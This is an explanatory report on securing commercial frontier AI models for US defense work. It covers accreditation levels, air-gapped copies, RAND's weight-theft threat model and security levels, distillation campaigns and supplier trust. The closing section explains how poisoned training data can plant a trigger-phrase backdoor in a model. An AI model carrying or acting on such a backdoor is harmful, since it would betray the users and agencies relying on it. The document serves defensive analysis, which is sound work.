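# Whether commercial frontier AI models can be made secure enough for defense and intelligence work

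## How commercial models reach classified networks, and what accreditation shows

Commercial frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems that private companies train and sell to the public. The best known are those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. The US Defense Department, which has also called itself the War Department since September 2025, uses such models for office work on unclassified networks and for intelligence and planning on some classified ones. People disagree about whether the models can be made secure enough for this work, partly because they mean different things by "secure".

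A commercial frontier model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. The developer trains each version once, on its own computers, adjusting the weights until the model predicts its training text well. Running the model takes much less computation. A computer combines the user's text with the weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can therefore run the model without the developer. This makes it possible to install a model on a network with no outside connection, but it also makes the weights worth stealing. The text users type, including any secrets, stays in logs and temporary memory and enters the weights only if someone later trains the model on it.

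"Secure" can mean at least four things here:

- The government's data is safe where the model runs.
- The weights are safe from theft, wherever a copy exists.
- The supplier and its product deserve trust, meaning that nobody has sabotaged the model or hidden something in it.
- The state can count on keeping the model and on controlling what it does.

Claude passed the first of these tests but, in the department's view, failed the last two. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In early 2026 the company and the department clashed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on "all lawful purposes". The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain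 risk, which the company is contesting in court, and began moving its classified work to other vendors. Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports Under Secretary Emil Michael's statement that about 90% had moved by September. The dispute was about terms of use and control, and had little to do with how well the servers running Claude protected data. Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model from any company, which data-protection rules would not have fixed.

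### How accreditation works

Accreditation is an official's formal decision that a system may handle data of a given sensitivity. It is mainly evidence about how safe data is where the model runs.

The process starts with the sensitivity of the data, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) uses to grade cloud environments by impact level (IL) in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). IL2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control, and IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or procurement records. IL5 adds unclassified national security systems. IL6 is for classified information up to Secret.

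DISA's guide stops at IL6 because DISA leaves work above Secret to other policies. The department still uses the term "IL7" in its announcements, and sources disagree on what it covers. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes it as the strictest level, for top secret and other highly sensitive information. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Outsiders can look up the requirements for IL6, but DISA's guide gives them none to check an IL7 claim against.

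Each impact level requires a set of controls, specific safeguards such as encrypting stored data or recording what administrators do. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* explains that a 2014 memo made FedRAMP, the federal government's common scheme for vetting cloud services, the minimum for all of the Defense Department's cloud services. FedRAMP has Low, Moderate and High baselines, and according to the same page, the department's cloud guide has used the Moderate baseline at every impact level and considered the High one at some. DISA adds its own controls, called FedRAMP+.

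Classified systems are also subject to CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems. Officials rate each system low, moderate or high separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The instruction then lists the controls for that combination of ratings, such as "Moderate-Moderate-High".

Secret data at IL6 must also be kept in dedicated cloud infrastructure, inside facilities approved for classified processing, according to STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024). Intelligence Community Directive 705 sets the standards for the secure rooms used for the most closely held intelligence.

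DISA first assesses the cloud service and, if satisfied, grants it a provisional authorization. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its authorization as a reusable certification, which spares each military customer from examining the same cloud from scratch. The customer then has to assess the system it wants to run there, and an authorizing official decides whether that system may operate. An official who approves it accepts the risk on behalf of the organization but does not certify that the system has no flaws. DISA sorts weaknesses into three categories of severity. The most severe are those that, if exploited, would directly and immediately cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

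### Running a copy behind an air gap

A company serves its model to the public over the internet, from data centers it owns or rents. A network behind an air gap has no connection to the outside world, so someone has to bring in a copy of the model's weights and the software that runs them, and install both on servers there. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes a 2024 deal to do this for Claude, in which Palantir supplied the software platform and AWS supplied the cloud. The result is a government-hosted commercial model, meaning the company's product running on systems that the government owns or that are reserved for it.

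Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in tightly controlled places. She said it worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

Updates have to come in the same way, because a new version means new weights. A replacement model must pass security reviews before it is installed on a classified system. A person close to Palantir called swapping models "simple", but approval can be slow. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". When the leading model changes every few months, users on air-gapped networks will often have an old one, and a fix for a newly discovered weakness presumably has to wait for the same approval.

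A developer cannot see how its model is used once a copy is on a classified network. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into a deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In the same filing, Anthropic said it cannot manipulate Claude once it is on classified military networks (Newsday, 2026). Anthropic had an incentive to say this because it was fighting its designation, but the claim is consistent with the architecture. Without a connection to the network, the developer cannot send the model commands or receive usage reports, so it cannot notice misuse or malfunction as it might with an ordinary customer.

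The developer decides everything about the model up to the handover, including which requests it will refuse. At that point the Pentagon relies on its own testing for protection, and Anthropic said in the filing that the Pentagon has the opportunity to test models before deploying them.

### What the department has signed and what it runs

For more than a year, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the department's classified networks. Anthropic said it was extensively deployed for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning, and cyber operations.

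On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight other companies: SpaceX (which had taken over xAI and its Grok models), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The list includes both model developers and firms that mainly supply clouds or chips. The War Department's release said the eight "will provide resources to deploy" their technology at IL6 and IL7, which describes future work. Breaking Defense reported that the companies' AI was "now approved" for both levels, but it also cited a spokesperson as saying that some firms were still finalizing their contracts, and it found no date for when the models would be available. DefenseScoop asked whether all eight already had authorization and got no answer. The announcement therefore doesn't show that all eight companies have accredited systems.

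By September there was firmer evidence for two of them. Michael said that all work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for command and intelligence, had moved off Claude months earlier, and that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. Deployment to the wider workforce was still only planned. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that month that "we're going to proliferate frontier models" to the Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programs (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*).

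Outsiders have since had less information. The Pentagon's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, lists only its top two officials on its website, and spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven program, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

The record is clearer on the unclassified side. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for its roughly three million personnel, with Gemini as the first model. It had 1.3 million users after five months. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) puts the number at almost 1.7 million by early July. In September, Mazol still put the total at 1.7 million and said about half a million of them used the portal nearly every day. He also said that when the administration took office, about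 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, on models built by the department's own laboratories.

Even for unclassified work, a commercial model can take months to go from announcement to approved use. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal (OpenAI, 2026, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). In June, the company expected a debut in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Users got it on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) calls months of security testing.

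Grok and ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on the same day. Both had cleared IL5, according to department press releases cited in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, keeps data within its environment, and OpenAI does not train on that data, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

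The restrictions can slow work down. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a privately paid Claude account at home got as much done as four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil could not access an email inbox.

### Digital escorts, leaking models and the Mythos test

The value of an accreditation depends on what the assessors get to see. In 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department sets citizenship requirements for people who handle its sensitive data. To satisfy officials worried about its foreign staff, Microsoft had arranged for US citizens with security clearances, called "digital escorts," to supervise the engineers' work. Many escorts lacked the skill to judge what the far more expert engineers were doing, and some were former military personnel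 with little coding experience.

ProPublica found that the arrangement lasted about a decade and that Pentagon officials under three presidents did not notice it. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the practice, but the security plan it submitted to the department, which ProPublica obtained, contained no reference to China-based operations or foreign engineers.

ProPublica described a risk of espionage in cloud maintenance generally, not a known theft. The risk is relevant to AI models because they run on the same kind of cloud. The escort rule complied with the wording of a security control but defeated its purpose, and assessors who worked from the company's plan had no way to tell. ProPublica reported that the department banned China-based personnel from its systems in September 2025 and required vendors to keep a record of maintenance by foreign engineers. Microsoft had by then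 stopped using China-based engineers for this work, but it would not tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts or engineers in other foreign countries.

An accredited system can also expose secrets to authorized users who are not meant to see them. Intelligence agencies restrict secrets by need to know, so an analyst working on Iraq can't read reports from agents in China. If an agency trained a model on both sets of files, training would blend them into one set of weights, with no record of which users may see which facts. The Iraq analyst might then get the names of agents in China by asking the right question. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German. An IL6 authorization would not prevent this, because it sets the highest classification of data the whole environment may hold rather than what each user may see.

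The usual remedy is to keep secrets out of the weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a separate library of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. It often erases the passages and the question when the session ends. The Iraq analyst's library holds no files on China, so the model has none to reveal. Agencies can then control access to the documents themselves, which they have long experience doing.

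Raymond's company sells part of this technology, so he is not neutral, but his reasoning holds if the library applies each user's permissions correctly and nobody trains the model on the secrets. The second condition is not assured. German mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing such training, which drew immediate criticism.

The most dramatic evidence against the security of accredited networks came from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, he said that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

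An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder version (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in a joint test by Anthropic and intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in the Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take Warner's line literally, since the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* adds that this was an internal exercise in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks, and that Warner mentioned it while arguing for mandatory testing of new models.

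The official's version is the safer one to rely on. It leaves open how serious the flaws were and whether the testers started from inside the network, a detail that matters a great deal where an outside attacker would first have to cross an air gap. Even so, a new tool found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours, which is evidence against treating accreditation as proof of safety. An authorization reflects its assessors' judgment about the threats they had in mind, and AI models have since made the search for flaws much faster. In a letter that the Associated Press also reported, more than 100 security specialists called Mythos "quite good" at such work but "not uniquely good". If they are right, an adversary would not need Mythos to find such weaknesses.

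### What accreditation leaves out

DISA's guide applies to cloud services that host the department's data. Its rules on the cloud provider's personnel, changes to the service, penetration testing and supply-chain risk cover the service being offered, so they largely don't apply to a developer that only supplies a model to someone else's cloud. Google is both a cloud provider and a developer, but authorization of the cloud service it sells to the department does not include an inspection of the laboratory that trains Gemini.

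The developer's offices, staff, training data and master copy of the weights therefore stay on the company's side of the boundary, mostly on internet-connected corporate systems. A thief who copied the weights there would get essentially the model that runs at IL6 without having to breach a government network, though they would get none of the government's data. An insider could also corrupt the training data or alter the weights before delivery. The government's own procedures would then carry the damaged copy across the air gap, and only the tests before deployment could catch it. A separate scale, the research organization RAND's five security levels, is the common measure of a developer's protection against theft. It grades a system by how capable an attacker it can withstand.

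## Protecting model weights from theft: RAND's security levels and where companies stand

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids almost all the cost of making the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. The thief needs only hardware to run the copy and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. The thief can also ignore the developer's rules on use. If the US military relies on the same model, a foreign intelligence service that stole the weights could test its copy for as long as it wanted to find inputs that make the model fail.

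The cost figures come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of who could steal weights, how, and what would stop them. The researchers interviewed 32 experts according to the method chapter, or 31 according to the conclusion. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and six did information security for the government. The rest were security professionals, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. The researchers also reviewed published work on attacks and held workshops where the experts could challenge each other's estimates.

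### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Attackers can run unauthorized code, steal credentials, undermine access controls, bypass them, exploit weaknesses specific to AI systems, get into closed networks, enter buildings, compromise suppliers or recruit people. Some attacks require few resources. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and a researcher's forgotten backup may have none of the protection of the main copy. Other methods, such as placing a spy in a job at the company, require a patient organization. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors against real systems.

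The list also includes air gaps, which matter for government-hosted models. The security firm ESET identified 17 malware frameworks over 15 years that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks, and it suspected that states were behind all of them. Many Secret and Top Secret networks run automatic tests for stray connections to the internet. One expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year. An air gap still makes theft much harder, but its operators have to keep checking for unintended connections.

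The experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defenses, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. The published scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions, though RAND discarded claims that known cases contradicted.

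Eight attack vectors scored 1 for all attackers up to OC3, the level of criminal syndicates and insiders, but higher for state-level attackers at OC4 or OC5. A company worried only about criminals can reasonably ignore those eight, but one whose model is used by the Pentagon can't, because that work gives foreign states another reason to attack it.

### What each security level adds

RAND defines five security levels, one for each of its five grades of attacker. It generally assigns a defensive measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it guards against. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

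| Level | What the system should stop | Attacker's means | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access controls, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Likely stops most professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside testing |
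| SL3 | Likely stops cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat program, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Isolated storage, hardware-enforced output limits, four independent layers |
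| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 experts years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure | Completely isolated networks, protection equal to Top Secret/SCI, eight independent layers |

SL2 consists mostly of good corporate practice applied everywhere. It is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, even authorized staff cannot read the weights directly. They work through software that makes copying difficult, or in a closed room with no network connection. RAND suggests letting at most 50 people work with the weights in such a room and at most 20 make copies. The company also screens its employees and hires skilled outsiders to attack it, giving them staff credentials so they can act as insiders.

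RAND's recommendations change at SL4 because states know about flaws in other people's software. A leading state may hold dozens of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered. China requires anyone who finds one to tell the government before telling the maker. RAND therefore relies on hardware instead of software for protection at critical points. It also asks for four independent layers of protection, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. One hardware measure is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed part of itself. The experts overwhelmingly favored it, but it was not ready for production in 2024.

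Under SL5, a company protects the weights much as an intelligence agency protects sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which agencies restrict by need to know even among people with a Top Secret clearance. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and anyone who enters the room housing it is supervised. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would likely require help from the national security community. Companies would also need new equipment to serve customers from a system this closed.

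The impact levels used in accreditation don't correspond to levels on this scale. For example, RAND includes the FedRAMP High standards in SL4, but as one item in a long list.

RAND's SL4 and SL5 are informed judgments about what would probably work. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed on fundamentals for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public evidence can't settle this disagreement, because the vast majority of top state attacks known to RAND's national security experts never became public. Putting every SL4 measure in place therefore doesn't prove that a company can withstand a foreign intelligence agency.

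### Limiting how fast data can leave

Frontier models are so large that copying one takes time, which gives defenders an unusual advantage. Defenders can use this by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, ideally with hardware that an intruder can't reprogram remotely.

Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, an attacker could copy all of them in about 27 minutes, perhaps before anyone noticed. At 1 megabit a second, the same theft would take about 185 days. Defenders would have many chances to spot the leak in that time, and the model would lose value as newer ones appeared.

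RAND's stricter example for SL4 limits all connections combined to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the 2-terabyte model, that is about 25 kilobits a second, so a full copy would take 20 years.

However, a thief may not need the full copy. Compressed weights still perform decently, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous, so RAND advises assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file's size. A thief who needed only 200 gigabytes would get them in about 18 days at 1 megabit a second, or in two years under the 5% rule. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

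The limit also restricts legitimate users. At 25 kilobits a second, a system can send about 3,000 characters of plain text each second, enough for perhaps 30 people receiving answers at 100 characters a second. That could be enough for a small group of analysts on a classified network, but a public chatbot would have to be spread over a great many separately limited machines. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely hinder legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it.

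In principle, a government-hosted copy with few users is easier to protect than the copies that serve the public. But securing that copy does not protect the others, and a thief will target the least secure one.

### Distillation and stolen know-how

An output limit works because weights are bulky. Some of the most valuable things an adversary can take from an AI company are not.

In distillation, an adversary sends the model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It doesn't need access to the weights, because the answers are the product that customers pay for. A billion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, make up about 4 gigabytes, or 0.2% of the 2-terabyte file in the example. Even the 5% rule would let out some 25 billion tokens a year.

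In a joint advisory of September 2026 on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. According to the advisory, the companies used proxy services called "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider cut them off. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

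The agencies go further and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and other House investigators also found that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms help supply the training data.

The agencies' evidence lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, though both came out later that year. DeepSeek has also invested heavily in hardware. RAND's 2026 study of stolen know-how cites analysts who estimate its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Distillation evidently reduces the work of catching up, but a company still needs a great deal of computing power to benefit from it.

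The advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share information with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. These measures deal with how customers use a model, not with the security of the servers that hold it. They also don't apply to an air-gapped copy, which outsiders can't query, though outsiders can still query the public version.

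Know-how is even harder to contain than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These insights are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. An insight may also fit into a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Because an engineer can remember it, a data-transfer limit of 1 megabit a second would not stop it from leaking.

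The study draws on a workshop and worksheets involving 20 experts, plus interviews. It identifies 44 attack vectors, most carried over from the 2024 list. The six new ones include surveillance, former employees, and elicitation, which means getting people to reveal things in conversation. The experts worried most about human sources. They rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, because these depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

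The main remedy is compartmentalization, so that few people know everything about any important project. At the highest security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and on-site housing. AI researchers, who are used to discussing ideas freely and can easily change employers, would presumably dislike these measures.

Stolen weights give an adversary a working copy of the model that US forces use. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model they build afterwards.

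### Where the companies stand

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* both promise stronger safeguards as models become more capable. When RAND reviewed such policies in 2024, they lacked concrete security plans, but they became more specific in 2025. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to protecting its more capable models against criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but excluded state programs that specifically target the company. That commitment falls short of RAND's SL4. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* refers directly to RAND's levels and recommends higher ones for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

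These are companies' promises about their own security. A foreign intelligence service trying to steal a model used by the US military would be the kind of attacker that Anthropic's 2025 commitment excluded.

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier cited reports about models from Meta and Mistral and counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

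The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that model weights are safe. Thieves can copy weights and leave the originals in place, so nothing goes missing. State-grade intruders typically stay hidden for years, and a state that had copied a model would have good reason to use it quietly. A company that discovered the theft might not announce it either.

In an October 2026 incident, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not exposed weights, source code or conversations, and that Cathedral overstated the risk.

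In the same month, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested*, 2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights.

If the companies are right, the model weights, their most heavily guarded asset, stayed safe both times. But know-how circulates in internal messages and executive meetings, so their claim that no weights were taken is only partly reassuring. In the Cathedral case, the attacker was a startup rather than a state, and it got in through a supplier's software, one of the routes on RAND's list.

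In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

### A draft standard for SL5

The most detailed plan for reaching the top level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, data-center operators and government specialists. The task force published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft's acknowledgments include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but this does not mean they endorse it.

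The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. It therefore starts with the slowest work, such as constructing buildings and persuading chipmakers to change their designs. Since SL5 is still a goal, presumably no company has it now.

The draft's threat model is RAND's OC5 attacker, equivalent to 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion. It proposes an air-gapped network for developing, training and internally using models. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the systems that handle the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing connection should stop an attacker from copying the weights out in bulk, even if every other defense fails. Larger transfers have to be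 carried by hand on encrypted drives.

The rule would be awkward for companies that train one model across several data centers, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the rule may make such training infeasible. They raise the possibility of synchronizing sites once a day by physical delivery, and ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be secure enough against a state.

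Current chips also fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, some of the protection for data in memory depends on the separate main processor, so the AI chip can't protect that data on its own if the main processor is compromised. Commercial chips also aren't designed to resist physical attacks.

The draft describes a company close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more inside the company than on the market. That only partly describes a company selling a commercial model for defense use. Such a company could train the model in an enclave and give the government a copy for a classified network, but it would also want to sell access over the internet. RAND warned in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice cannot defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The company could keep its newest model off the market until it had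 a better one, but it would lose considerable revenue.

The remaining open questions concern training data from outside the company and the company's own staff. Outside data may contain hidden attacks that nobody can reliably detect, so the draft requires companies to quarantine and screen it while research continues. For staff, the draft proposes five tiers of vetting and monitoring, with two-person rules in the most sensitive areas. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest approximation of government clearances that is feasible for a private company, but they are not sure it is strong enough without the government's involvement.

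## Whether the supplier can be trusted: foreign staff, compromised inputs and vendor control

Securing the servers and the weights achieves little if someone sabotaged the model before delivery or if its maker can withdraw it during a war. US procurement law treats these dangers as supply-chain risk, a term Congress has defined twice.

The older definition, in 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is part of a law that lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from national security systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it, to spy on it or degrade it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. It covers "any person", not only an adversary, including anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Two courts reached opposite results about Anthropic in 2026 partly because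 of these differences.

The legal fight mixed together the worries that a company's staff may include people working for a foreign power, that someone may have corrupted the data, software or chips used to build the model, and that the company may disable or change its product.

### Foreign staff

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration of 17 March 2026 that the company's employees from China raised "adversarial risk" because China's National Intelligence Law could oblige them to help Chinese spies. That law, passed in 2017, requires Chinese citizens and organizations to support state intelligence work. Michael accepted that rival companies run the same risk but said their assurances reduced it.

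Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered in his own declaration that employees with US security clearances had built the company's models for classified networks. The department's counterintelligence agency had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

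The danger Michael described is real. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of economic espionage for stealing files about the company's AI computing systems. But Anthropic's rivals face this danger too. An executive's assurance can't change what Chinese law requires of an employee or stop Beijing from pressuring the employee's relatives. Tighter internal controls would reduce the risk, but Anthropic could adopt those too. Judge Lin wrote that by August, "trust" was the only factor unique to Anthropic that the department still relied on.

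American companies depend heavily on foreign researchers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Many of these researchers are presumably citizens or permanent residents, so a rule against "foreign persons" would affect a smaller share. It could still affect a great many, as some 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had studied as undergraduates in China.

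### The June 2026 export-control letter

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export or transfer two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any country or to any foreign person anywhere. In export-control law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person such as a refugee. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to their country of nationality. The requirement therefore applied even to Anthropic's own employees in its American offices if they were foreign persons.

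Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so to comply it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, and locked out its own foreign-person employees. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access.

The settlement covered only those two models. Just Security points out that the government could still take similar action against a future model from any company. Administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from any access to frontier models, and they left the idea out of an executive order that month only because industry objected.

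### Vetting people by what they can reach

Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have been subject to the deemed-export rule for decades. They manage compliance with technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. A plan typically covers physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

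An AI company would have to adapt the template. Companies in other industries can log who opened which controlled file, but a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file, for example when a tester checks whether the model can help design a weapon. Just Security therefore recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

The depth of vetting would depend on the harm a person could do:

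- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous weapons or hacking skills, would face questions about regular travel to certain countries and continuing contacts or business ties there.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face scrutiny modeled on government clearances, including continuous vetting.

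This puts the effort where the damage could be greatest, and it judges people by their conduct and contacts instead of their nationality. However, Chinese nationals aren't covered by the license exceptions for citizens of partner countries, and the government has a policy of denying them licenses for military technical data, so companies would probably have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests. Vetting also can't reliably identify someone with a clean record whom a foreign service recruits later, and the SL5 standard questions whether private vetting is strong enough without government involvement.

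California law is another obstacle, since most frontier labs are headquartered there. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer who commissions an outside background report on someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and tell the person that they can request a copy. A counterintelligence check loses much of its value if its subject can read it. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. The government could do the sensitive part itself, as a June presidential memorandum offers, and give the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a few defined jobs.

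### Hidden faults in data, software and chips

Even a company with entirely loyal staff could deliver a sabotaged model, because an attacker can plant text in the training data. That text can teach the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then to misbehave. Such a hidden response is called a backdoor.

Attackers could also tamper with the software that trains or runs a model to alter its weights or copy its users' prompts. In a similar attack discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and about 18,000 customers installed the update. An altered chip could in principle also change weights or copy prompts, at a level that software can't inspect, though making one and getting it into the right data center would take far more resources.

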